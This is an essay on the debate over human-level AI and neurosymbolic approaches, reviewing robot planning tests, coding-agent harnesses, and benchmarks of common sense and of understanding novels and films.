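
Veres made some testable predictions. He expected networks to do well where examples are plentiful and to plan badly, and said that writing complex code requires symbolic reasoning. Coding agents now plan and write large programs, so either they reason symbolically or complex code doesn't require it. He also said he had found no model that could reliably tell what "it" refers to in "The dog chased the cat but it got away" and "The dog chased the cat but it tripped and fell". A reader tried each sentence five times on GPT-3, which was right every time.

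### Has human-level AI already arrived?

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson summarized their case for the University of California. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and by depth within each. They do not require perfection or mastery of everything, because no person would qualify. They also do not require a machine to think as people do.

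Chen and his colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The first is ordinary conversation, and in a 2025 Turing test judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as winning a gold medal at an academic olympiad or solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. They argued that models had reached the first two. Models have since made a start on the third by solving open problems in mathematics.

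Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature*, and Marcus posted a longer version as *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accused Chen's group of weakening the definition of general intelligence. In their view, the term has always meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and benchmarks measure something narrower. Companies can train models on material that resembles a test, and those models may do worse on real problems that differ only slightly.

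They also objected to judging intelligence by behavior. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had not seen before, but nobody concludes that pigeons can reason flexibly. In a more recent study, language models often gave news sources the same ratings as people did. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers.

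The two objections do not fit together very well. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus defend a definition from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that is also a standard of behavior, since it concerns how well an agent achieves goals in many environments. The news study is relevant under either standard, because a reader who is confident on little evidence will make mistakes that others can observe.

Their economic evidence is weaker. It includes studies from 2023 of how many work tasks AI could do, and an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. The studies are out of date, and the estimate depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do.

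Philosophers discussed the article in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin argued that a large enough look-up table could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. The objection that such a table would be larger than the visible universe did not sway him, because his point was that good answers do not logically require intelligence. This is true, but like Searle's Chinese room, it does not show any limit on what a machine can do.

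Daniel Story found a gap that bears more directly on the usual definition of human-level AI. Chen's group defines it as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, but dismisses tasks that involve a body as a human bias. Whether models qualify depends partly on how many of these bodily tasks count as cognitive.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, asked for evidence that a model's behavior goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain. No machine could meet that demand, because a complete account of any machine's mechanism explains its behavior, and the same may be true of brains.

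### Robots and the Tower of Hanoi

If Marcus is right, hybrid systems should do best on tasks that follow strict rules but differ from the training examples. The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient test. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves for *n* disks, so seven for three disks and fifteen for four.

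In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues at Tufts University (2026) had a simulated robot arm play a version with colored blocks. One of the systems they compared was π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. They trained it further on 300 episodes, half of them complete three-block games.

The other competitor was a neurosymbolic system that saw only 50 demonstrations of a preprogrammed robot arm stacking blocks. It used these and some labels supplied by people to work out what must be true before each action and what changes afterward. A conventional planner then found the sequence of moves, and small neural networks carried them out. The researchers also tested a version of π0 that received a perfect plan, one instruction at a time.

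| | π0 alone | π0 with a perfect plan | Neurosymbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success with four blocks, not seen in training | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy used in training (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus took these results as support for hybrids. The results are impressive, and the energy saving is very large, but the three-block result mostly reflects a difference in grasping. If π0 succeeds at each of the seven moves 87% of the time, independently of the others, it should finish 0.87<sup>7</sup>, or 38%, of its games. The neurosymbolic system, at 99% per move, should finish 0.99<sup>7</sup>, or 93%. The actual figures were 34% and 95%, so a difference in planning is hardly needed to explain the gap. Duggan and colleagues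 also report that π0 failed mainly because its movements were inaccurate.

The four-block game is better evidence for Marcus. By the same calculation, π0 should have won about six of 50 games (12%), but it won none. It seemed to be replaying the three-block game, moving the first block to the right-hand platform instead of the middle one. This resembles the failure of the network that could copy only even numbers. But the version with a perfect plan made the same mistake after receiving the correct instruction, so adding a symbolic planner is not enough if the network doesn't follow the plan.

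The plan does not have to come from a symbolic program, either. GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025, produced an optimal plan 84% of the time when given pictures of the start and goal. The other 16% of its plans were invalid, whereas a conventional planner with a correct description of the puzzle does not produce invalid plans.

Eight months later, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Vector-Quantized World Model*, tested the four-disk puzzle on a real robot. They trained two leading neural systems on fragments of at most five moves, then tested them on the full fifteen-move solution. On average the systems got 5% and 3% of the way through. The team's own system, trained on similar fragments, completed the puzzle every time. It groups camera images into a limited set of states, learns which states can follow which, and searches for the shortest path to the goal.

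Marcus could cite this result as support too, since the search is explicit. But the system learned its states from images, and nobody gave them names or wrote rules for them. Search and learning are also the two methods Sutton recommends in *The Bitter Lesson*. The experiment shows that a robot benefits from planning ahead, but not whether it needs symbols that a person can read.

Hybrids also do well at simulated housework, which is closer to the robot servant that Schank wanted. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a neural network looks for the few facts that matter to a task and passes them to a symbolic planner. The combination completed 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in one simulated home, and a small network with a planner was more reliable than a much larger network alone.

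All these tasks have a fairly small set of objects and actions. Stein, Naik and colleagues, who work on hybrids themselves, admit in *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models* (2025) that systems which train a network together with symbolic reasoning are hard to train and scale, and that this has limited them to simple problems. Marcus likewise described the Tufts system as built for one purpose and called the neurosymbolic approach "not a panacea".

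Abstract puzzles also provide some evidence. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger wrote a program with no neural network for ARC-AGI-2, a set of colored-grid puzzles that each require working out a new rule. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's own puzzles, which they report is better than either system alone. They do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

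### Do coding agents vindicate Marcus?

Marcus now says the companies have quietly taken his advice. According to Infobae, he told an interviewer in November 2026 that everyone surrounds their language models with conventional programming "but nobody wants to admit it". Engineers call this surrounding software a harness. It passes information to the model, runs the programs the model calls, stores notes and limits what the model can do.

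His best example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of the assistant's harness, which ran to more than 500,000 lines. One study estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

Explicit rules help make neural networks more reliable. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to give answers in an exact format, and it complied 93% of the time. A programmed rule that blocked every other format raised this to 100%. Similarly, a company that wants to limit refunds to $500 is safer putting the limit in the payment program than in the model's instructions.

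A coding agent is a neurosymbolic system by the broad definition, since it joins a neural network to compilers, tests and other explicit programs. The accusation of secrecy is less convincing, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published articles about harnesses, though they call the work software engineering.

It is harder to say how much of the agents' ability comes from the harness. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the grid puzzles, consists of games whose rules the player must discover. Its organizers test models with the same minimal harness and also with a harness that uses the memory features each company designed for its model.

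| | Minimal harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.9% | 99.1% |

The harness makes a large difference, but here it adds better use of memory, not rules about the games. Better models raised the best score with the minimal harness from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% in November. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said his team deletes instructions and code it no longer needs whenever a new model comes out. He said that apart from the visual interface, most of what remains is security, permissions and automatic checks.

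The harness is also very different from what earlier advocates of symbols thought was missing. Schank's programs contained rules about restaurants and Cyc contained rules about kettles, but a harness contains almost no knowledge about the subject of the work. The network supplies that knowledge, selects which program to run and often writes the program.

Marcus's claim is also awkward for anyone who thinks human-level AI is far off. If networks need symbolic tools, and ordinary compilers and test programs count, then the missing part was always available and companies have already added it. Marcus avoids this conclusion by calling the present additions "patches" and saying that researchers need to start from scratch. In that case, the agents' success does not vindicate the design he has in mind, because nobody has built it yet.

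## First dispute: can knowledge of everyday events be learned from text?

The language model inside a coding agent learned most of its knowledge of the world from text. Many advocates of symbolic AI had thought that a machine could not acquire common sense this way. Their argument, which they seldom spelled out, ran roughly as follows:

1. Writers leave out what they expect readers to know already.
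2. Readers already have common sense, so writers leave it out.
3. A machine that learns only from text will therefore never acquire it.

Lenat relied on something like this when he planned to have people type in a million entries before Cyc did any serious reading. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern designed a test of common sense on which they thought a large collection of English text "would likely not help much".

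The third step is the weak one, because a fact that nobody states can still affect what people write. For example, hardly anyone writes that the dead don't speak, but in most crime stories the victim doesn't speak after the murder.

### Why Randy stopped his chemotherapy

Lenhart Schubert, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, offered a good test case in 2015, in which a man named Randy learns that his cancer is terminal and decides to stop chemotherapy and enter a hospice program that provides palliative care. The question is why he decides this.

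Schubert's *What Kinds of Knowledge are Needed for Genuine Understanding?* lists what a reader has to know. Patients with a terminal illness usually die within a few months. Chemotherapy can prolong life but causes suffering, and it won't help a terminal patient for long. Palliative care relieves pain, and people try to avoid pain that brings no benefit. The reader must also assume that Randy knows all this.

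Some of the knowledge is about what ordinary verbs imply. If Randy stops chemotherapy, he must have been receiving it. If he learns that his cancer is terminal, it is terminal, but if he only dreams that it is, he may be healthy.

Schubert did not believe this question was within "the near-term reach" of any existing system, unless programmers added the necessary facts specifically for it. He also doubted that any current learning technique, including deep learning, could begin to answer it. He thought a program would need tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of pieces of knowledge, in a notation about as expressive as English. In his view, a learning program could not invent such a notation for itself.

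Schubert was more hopeful about text as a source. His group's software had already extracted about 200 million simple claims from text, such as that a person may forget a password. People who checked the claims judged about 80% of them reasonable, but they supported only weak conclusions. For example, from the claim that a person may have hair, a program could conclude that Dana, a person, may have hair. Schubert still expected a program that started with some core knowledge to learn the rest by reading, sooner than a robot could learn it from experience.

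Today's language models easily explain Randy's decision, and they also identify it as strange if he had only dreamed the diagnosis. Nobody entered the facts on Schubert's list or designed a notation for them. Schubert may have been right about the systems of 2015, since transformers date from 2017. But transformers are a form of deep learning, and they were able to answer questions like his within ten years.

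A correct answer to one question doesn't show how a model reached it. Well before Schubert's example, researchers were trying to measure what programs learn about events from text, but their tests often turned out to measure something else.

### Counting events in the news

Chambers and Jurafsky, in *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains* (2008), tried to extract something like Schank's scripts from about a million news articles. They assumed that if the same person takes part in several events in an article, those events probably belong to one story. Their program worked roughly as follows:

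1. A parser finds the verbs in an article, along with their subjects and objects.
2. A second component works out which words refer to the same person.
3. The program records every pair of events that involve this person, and the person's role in each. For example, the object of "arrest" may also be the object of "convict".
4. It compares how often each pair occurs with how often it would occur by chance.

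The comparison uses a quantity called pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

`PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]`

Here *P*(*a*, *b*) is the share of recorded pairs that consist of events *a* and *b*, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are the shares of the individual events.

Suppose that one event in 1,000 is an arrest and one in 2,000 is a conviction. If the two were unrelated, they would make up one pair in 2 million. If they actually make up one pair in 20,000, they occur together 100 times as often as they would by chance, and the PMI is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6.

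Now suppose that the person says something in one event out of ten. By chance, arrests and speech would make up one pair in 10,000. If the real figure is one in 9,000, the PMI is only 0.1. In this invented example, arrests occur with speech more than twice as often as with convictions, but the program still correctly links arrests with convictions.

To predict what else happens in a story, the program adds up each candidate event's scores with all the events it has been given. For someone who pleaded, admitted something and was convicted, its top prediction was that a court sentenced him. Its top six also included parole, an indictment and a fine. The program had learned part of a script for criminal trials without a programmer writing it.

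Chambers and Jurafsky then ordered the events in each chain using a classifier trained on articles in which people had marked the order of events. When they compared the true order of events in an article with random orders, the program scored the true order higher 75% of the time.

To test what the program had learned about events, Chambers and Jurafsky removed one event at a time from 69 articles and had the program rank about 9,000 verbs as possible replacements. Over 740 such tests, it ranked the right verb 1,160th on average. A simpler program that counted verbs in the same article, without tracking who did what, ranked it 1,826th. Following a person through the story clearly helped, but a program that ranks the right verb 1,160th has learned little about what happens next. Comparing it with people is unfair, however, because Chambers and Jurafsky did not claim that a person could solve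 these tests.

The chains also reflected what newspapers print. The employment chain included births and deaths because the articles included obituaries. Newspapers report trials and resignations, but not that somebody ate lunch and paid for it. The critics' argument holds fairly well for this kind of text, since reporters look for events that readers don't expect.

### Four sentences and two endings

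Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016), in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, agreed that chains learned from news contained little about everyday life. They also pointed out that a program could do very well on the missing-event test by always guessing that the person said something.

The researchers considered using personal blogs, which describe ordinary days, but found them too rambling. Instead they paid 932 people online to write roughly 50,000 stories of five short sentences each. This gives the critics some support, since the researchers had to pay people to write down everyday events in a form that programs of the time could use.

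In the Story Cloze Test, a program reads the first four sentences of such a story and chooses between two endings. In one item, Jim gets his first credit card in college. He has no job, so he buys everything with the card, and he graduates with a debt of $10,000. He realizes that he was foolish to spend so much. The program must choose whether he makes a plan to repay the debt or opens another credit card.

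People got every item right, partly because the researchers had discarded any that their checkers found unclear. The best program scored 58.5%, while guessing would score about 50%. Event chains scored 47.8% after training on news and 49.4% after training on the new stories. The chains recorded too little about each event to be useful here. For example, they represented going to a homeless shelter and going to the beach in the same way.

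Mostafazadeh and colleagues thought it safe to assume that any program that did well would have some deeper understanding of stories. A year later, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) reported in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* that a simple program scored 72.4% without using the stories. It used only the length of the two endings and short sequences of words and letters from them.

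The same person had written both endings of each pair, but people write differently when they have to make up something wrong, and the program detected that difference. The wrong endings were slightly shorter on average and had fewer pronouns, fewer exclamation marks and more negative words such as "hates".

Schwartz and colleagues also tried a small language model. When it chose the ending with the higher probability after the story, it scored only 55%, because some sentences are likely after almost anything. They corrected for this by dividing by the ending's probability without the story:

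`score = P(ending | story) / P(ending)`

Suppose a story is about a funeral. "He was happy" might have a probability of 0.002 on its own and 0.001 after the story, while "He wept at the grave" might rise from 0.00001 to 0.0005. The happy ending is still more probable, but dividing each ending's probability after the story by its probability on its own gives the happy ending a score of 0.5 and the sad one a score of 50. With this correction, the model scored 67.7%.

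In 2018 OpenAI's first GPT model scored 86.5% on the Story Cloze Test, up from a previous best of 77.6%. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, describes how they first trained the model to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books, including romances and adventure stories, and then trained it further on labeled examples of each task. Novels are a better source of knowledge about everyday events than newspapers because they show characters eating, quarreling and borrowing money.

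GPT might still have picked up the same clues as the style program. In *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction*, Cui, Che and colleagues (2019) checked this for a system built on BERT, a similar network from Google, by testing it with and without the stories. They also used a newer version of the test from *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, for which Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) had collected new endings with fewer clues.

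| | Endings alone | Story and endings |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 80.6% | 90.1% |
| Newer test | 69.1% | 82.0% |

Most of the system's success on the original test did not depend on the story. Even the newer endings contained enough clues for it to do much better than chance without the story. But reading the story eliminated 49% of its errors on the original test and 42% on the newer one, and the style of the endings alone can't explain that improvement. The network had learned something about how everyday events continue, though much less than a score of 90% suggests.

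### The trophy and the suitcase

Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto had already proposed a test that was supposed to make such tricks useless. It uses Winograd schemas, named after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, in which changing one word changes what the pronoun refers to. The best-known one is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" makes it refer to the suitcase.

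A program seems to need the same knowledge of relative sizes to answer correctly as it would for Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen. The tester picks one version of each schema at random. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both versions, so it will be right half the time, no better than guessing.

The designers also tried to exclude simple associations between words. They rejected a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant, and one about a racecar passing a school bus, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Good schemas were hard to write, and Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour.

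*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the only contest, held in 2016. Six programs attempted 60 similar pronoun problems, taken from existing texts and intended as a qualifying round. The best program, which used a neural network, got 58%. Most of the others used explicit knowledge, but their builders had entered only what the published examples required, and the programs did no better than chance on new examples. According to the organizers' web page, also titled *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, nobody won a prize and there was no second round.

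Three years later the test was effectively solved. In May 2019 a language model with some extra training scored 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and in November another reached 90.1%. People score about 95%. The winning method was to train a large network on text and then on similar problems, although Levesque's test had seemed to require explicit reasoning about sizes and motives.

Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped design the challenge, were among Kocijan's co-authors on a paper about its defeat. They concluded that success on the test was not a good measure of common sense after all. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in a 2011 email to Davis, warning that engineers would find clever ways to solve this one kind of problem without solving the problem of understanding.

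Part of the trouble was that some sentences could still be answered by word association. In one schema, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People often talk about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees, so a program can use that association to answer without understanding the accident. Other researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273.

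The 37 easy sentences can't explain the result on their own. A score of 90.1% means 246 correct answers. Even if the model got all 37 right, it also got 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%. But people had picked out the 37 by eye, and a network may use clues in the others that people miss.

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, who had achieved the 90.1%, raised this concern about their own result in *WinoGrande* (2019). They had paid people online to write a much larger set of about 44,000 problems, and found a subtler flaw in many of them. In one, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored some blocks because he found "them" exciting. "Loved" and "exciting" are both positive, so a program can match the two words without knowing anything about monkeys or toys.

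They built a filter to remove such problems. A network turned each problem into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained many very simple classifiers on random subsets of the collection. If the classifiers could usually predict a problem's answer from its numbers, the researchers assumed the problem contained a clue and moved it out of the main set. About 12,000 harder problems remained.

On these problems, people scored 94.0%. The best model scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 problems and 59.4% with the smallest training set. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that earlier tests had probably overestimated how much common sense machines had. The large effect of training supports this warning, since someone with common sense should not need thousands of examples to answer questions about monkeys and toys.

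However, the line between a clue and knowledge is not always clear. One item cited as flawed depends on the association between lions and predators, but that lions are predators is also a fact about lions. Expecting an animal to play with what excites it is also a crude form of common sense. The objection to such shortcuts is that they fail when the obvious association gives the wrong answer, so problems of that kind are a better test.

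Later models also needed far less practice. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 87.5% after seeing only a few examples. It made about twice as many errors as people do, but fewer than the 2019 model made after 41,000 practice problems. GPT-4 must have learned most of what it used during its general training.

In 2022, Kocijan and colleagues still described common sense as one of AI's major unsolved problems. Their evidence included Marcus and Davis's tests of GPT-3, such as the lawyer in the bathing suit, which today's models pass.

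### Knowledge or memorized answers?

Levesque and his colleagues doubted that more text would help unless the answers were on the web. The answers have now been online for years, so a recent model may have memorized the answer to the question about the trophy. Researchers have several ways to avoid this problem.

The simplest approach is to keep the questions or answers secret. Davis wrote another 60 schemas in 2015 and has never published them. Sakaguchi and colleagues withheld the answers to their final test set, but this made the set inconvenient to use, so most researchers report scores on a different set of 1,267 problems whose answers are public.

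*WinoWhat* rewords those 1,267 problems. A model that knows why a big trophy won't fit in a suitcase should do about as well on a paraphrase as on the original, while one that has memorized the original sentence should do worse. A lower score doesn't prove memorization, though, because a paraphrase can also be clumsier or more ambiguous than the original.

Another method is to ask for a reason. Kocijan and colleagues noted that models that chose the right noun often could not pick the correct explanation for their choice. This is useful evidence against the models of that period, but the test is less useful now, because training data that includes the answer to a famous example probably includes the explanation too.

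*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) tested 30 models on the same 3,300 multiple-choice questions in six European languages and found that their scores varied by language. The models' ability to answer at least some of the questions therefore depends on the language used, whereas a bilingual person who knows a fact in English usually knows it in French too.

The models in that study did well on history, geography and mathematics but worse on celebrities, music, movies and news. A lack of text can't fully explain the weaker results on these everyday subjects, because people write about celebrities constantly. The results also give the critics only limited support, because quiz questions about singers don't test knowledge of what happens at a restaurant. And the study used open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, so its results may not apply to the leading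 commercial systems.

Few current benchmarks test what models know about ordinary events. In *NARRABENCH*, Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025) listed 50 tasks involved in understanding narratives and compared the list with 78 existing benchmarks. They estimated that the benchmarks covered only about 27% of the tasks well, and half of the benchmarks had no data available. Events were among the areas that researchers had almost completely neglected. The neglected tasks include recognizing the routine a story follows and explaining what caused what, the two main jobs of Schank's programs.

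Researchers have recently paid more attention to tests on whole books, so the best evidence that models know about restaurants and birthday parties is still rather informal. Models answer both the old examples and newly invented ones, and their answers are seldom absurd. This is enough to show that they have a great deal of this knowledge, but not to give an error rate or identify which kinds of events they still get wrong.

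### What writers leave out

The critics were right that people rarely state common-sense facts, but wrong to conclude that a machine could not learn them from text. Schubert's list about Randy suggests two reasons.

Some of these facts are not so rare in text. Hospices publish leaflets about palliative care, and patients describe the effects of chemotherapy. A human reader may come across an explanation of one only once or twice, but language models are trained on far more text than any person could read. If one page in a million explains a fact, a collection of ten billion pages contains 10,000 explanations of it.

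Other facts on the list are almost never written down, such as that a person who stops doing something must have been doing it before. Yet nearly every text is consistent with this rule. When a text says that Randy stopped chemotherapy, a model will predict the rest better if it assigns a higher probability to mentions of the treatment he had already received. Training favors better predictions, so the model can learn the rule even if no one states it in the training text.

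Schubert gave an example that seemed to require more than text. In a children's story, Frank and Rosy see a nest in an apple tree, wonder whether there are eggs in it, and climb up to find out. The story doesn't explain that the nest blocks their view of any eggs from the ground. Schubert thought a program would have to build a picture of the scene to work this out, so his group had begun to make three-dimensional models of such scenes.

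Language models can explain why the children climb the tree, but many of today's models have also learned from images, so their answers don't show what can be learned from text alone. The first GPT and BERT learned only from text, so they are clearer evidence, but the tests they passed were full of clues to the answers.

A narrower version of the critics' claim still holds. Some knowledge, such as how tightly to hold an egg while climbing down a tree, is hard to put into words and has little effect on what people write. Dreyfus thought much of common sense was bodily know-how of this sort. A model can learn from text that eggs break and that climbers need a free hand, but it can't control a robot's grip without data from cameras, sensors or practice.

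This limits what a machine can learn from text, but engineers can give a machine other things to learn from. The problem is more serious for the approach the critics preferred, because people can't type knowledge into Cyc if they can't put it into words.

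## Second dispute: do today's systems understand whole novels and films?

A program such as SAM or a language model can answer questions about a restaurant story by using information about what usually happens in restaurants. This works well for very short stories because little changes in them. A novel has thousands of sentences, and its readers have to keep track of what happens in that particular book, including events nobody would expect.

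Suppose a woman tells her brother in chapter 2 that she has sold their father's watch, and in chapter 30 it turns up in her drawer. Readers have to remember what she said, realize she lied, and work out that her brother still believes her. They may also see why she was nervous in chapter 11. Knowing what people usually do with watches helps little with these inferences. A good twist depends on them, because it overturns something readers believed and explains details they had already noticed.

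Ou and Lapata (2026) point out in *Storyline Trees* that a technical document has headings that show its organization, while a novelist leaves readers to infer the connections. A character's motive may appear hundreds of pages before the act it explains. Many language models can now take in a whole novel at once, but that does not mean they can connect such evidence. Following a new novel and following a new film are both tasks in a bet between Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

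### True and false claims about new novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 67 books, all but four published in 2023 or 2024. People who had read the books wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false claim that differed as little as possible. The test is called NoCha, for "a novel challenge".

NoCha's official page gives an example from the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. Nusis, an expert in such things, examines a "reagents key" found in a wooden chest. The true claim is that, despite her skills, she cannot work out what kind of portal it opens. The false claim is that her skills let her work this out. She fails because the object is a cure for a poison. A model that relied on what experts can usually do would choose the wrong claim.

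The model receives the entire book, about 98,600 words on average, and judges one claim at a time. It scores only if it gets both claims in a pair right, so guessing would give 25%. This rule excludes some lucky answers. For one murder mystery, a model checking the true claim found the author's early hints about how the first victim dies, but when checking the false claim it answered that there were no such hints.

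The best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of the pairs and about 77% of the single claims right. Other people who had read the books agreed with the labels on 97.4% of a sample of single claims, so 77% is the fairer figure to compare with theirs. If people's mistakes were independent, they would get about 95% of pairs right.

For some pairs, annotators also recorded how much of the book a reader needed to judge the claims. The commercial models averaged 60% on pairs that needed only one or two sentences, 48% on those that needed a longer passage, and 42% on those that needed the whole book. They also did better on historical novels (56%) than on fantasy and other speculative fiction (39%). This would be consistent with the models filling gaps with knowledge of the real world, though the speculative books were also longer on average.

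These results date from June 2024, and companies have released several generations of models since. They still show that finding a sentence in a long text is much easier than understanding a story. GPT-4-Turbo had a perfect score on a standard test of finding a sentence planted in a long document, but it got only 40% of the NoCha pairs right.

### Finding a plot hole

A reader who keeps track of a story should notice when it contradicts itself. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, built a test called FlawedFictions on this idea. They made each plot hole as follows:

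1. A language model divides a story into three acts and picks out a fact from the first, such as a character's nationality.
2. It rewrites the story as if that fact were false, changing whatever else has to change.
3. The program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
4. People check that the result really contains a contradiction.

The test has 207 stories with a plot hole and 207 without, averaging 731 words. Nine English undergraduates judged whether stories in a sample of 50 had a plot hole, and were right 76% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored 76%, while several other models did little better than guessing.

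People mostly overlooked details, while models misread what was there, for example by treating a character's bluff as a contradiction or objecting to magic in a fairy tale. The equal scores therefore don't mean that the model read the stories as the students did.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell to 56% on longer stories, which averaged about 2,700 words. The best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 61%, and guessing would score about 50%. Ahuja and colleagues did not report a human score for these stories, so it is unclear how much people's scores would also drop.

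One reason for the drop may be that the number of possible contradictions grows much faster than the length of the story. At 15 words a sentence, a story of 731 words has about 49 sentences, which form roughly 1,200 pairs. A novel the length of those in NoCha would have about 6,600 sentences and over 21 million pairs. People remember the current state of the story and notice when something doesn't fit, instead of comparing every pair, and a model needs some equivalent.

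The models in this test date from early 2025 or before, so its scores are also a poor guide to today's best systems.

### Who believes what

To follow a plot, readers also need to know what each character believes. Some tests use multiple-choice questions to measure this. *EvolvTrip* (2025), for instance, used GPT-4o to write questions about literary characters' beliefs, emotions, intentions and desires. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but a model can sometimes find the right one by ruling out the other options.

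*LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, November 2026) instead requires written answers to 6,327 questions about 94 films released since 2023. One asks how Logan's trust in Wade has changed by a late scene in *Deadpool & Wolverine*. Wade promises Logan that an agency can repair his ruined world, then admits half an hour later that he isn't sure. Near the end, Logan sees the agency refuse. A complete answer has to connect scenes up to 83 minutes apart.

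Each question comes with a list of claims that a complete answer must include. When the models read the screenplay, and so did not have to interpret pictures or sound, the best one stated only 51% of the required claims. It contradicted about 10% of them, so it omitted claims more often than it contradicted them.

Another model's scores combine completeness and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.61 on questions about a character's own false belief, 0.31 on what one character thinks another believes, and 0.20 on what one character thinks another believes about a third. This looks like a real weakness in following who knows what, although only 112 questions were of the last kind.

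It is hard to tell how far these models fall short of people, because there is no human score for comparison. Someone who understood the film perfectly might also leave out half of what the list requires. A language model wrote the questions, and two people who checked a sample agreed that the facts were right for only 80% of the claims. The models tested were open-weight ones, which anyone can download, rather than the strongest commercial systems.

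### Watching the film

Two tests of film comprehension do include human scores. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues, 2025) used 868 pairs of true and false claims about 53 old films. People watched each film once and answered from memory.

In *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about 61 popular films that are probably out of copyright. One asks why a character didn't leave the scene right after committing a murder. People could go back to the film while answering.

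The table gives the results for the best model in each test. Guessing would score 25% in both.

| What the model received | Zaranis and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Bamman and colleagues: Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No part of the film | 45.4% | 26.6% |
| Still frames only | 37.9% | 39.3% |
| Dialogue only | 58.9% | 48.1% |
| Pictures and dialogue | 63.8% | 61.1% |
| *People* | *84.1%* | *82.0%* |

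Both models trailed people by about 20 percentage points. The tests and models differ, so the similar gaps do not show a lack of progress between the first column and the second. Gemini 3 Flash is also a smaller, faster model than Google's best.

Both models got much more from the dialogue than from the pictures, perhaps partly because they had trouble finding the right frames. When Zaranis and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro frames from the relevant scene instead of frames spread over the whole film, its score on a subset of claims rose from 59.4% to 74.0%. The people also heard the soundtrack, while the model had only subtitles, so some of the remaining gap may come from missing sound rather than a failure to follow the plot.

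*CineSubBench* (2026) uses only the subtitles of 1,012 films, so that it can test text-only models. This makes testing cheaper but leaves out anything the characters do without talking about it. In the test by Shaar and colleagues, the model that produced 51% of the required claims when given the screenplay produced only 16% when given subtitles.

### Keeping memorized plots out

The table also shows why memorization is a problem for such tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 45.4% of the pairs right from the title and year alone, although the researchers had favored films with few online reviews. It had probably learned about some of the films in training. With only a published synopsis, it scored 27.9%, barely better than guessing, so the claims evidently concern things that a short synopsis leaves out.

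Bamman and colleagues dealt with memory more directly. They gave three large models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, only the title and year of each film. Each model answered about 40% of the original 779 questions correctly. The researchers then discarded 151 questions, which lowered the scores to about 25%. They did not test these three models on the films themselves, so the results don't show how well the models would have done after seeing them.

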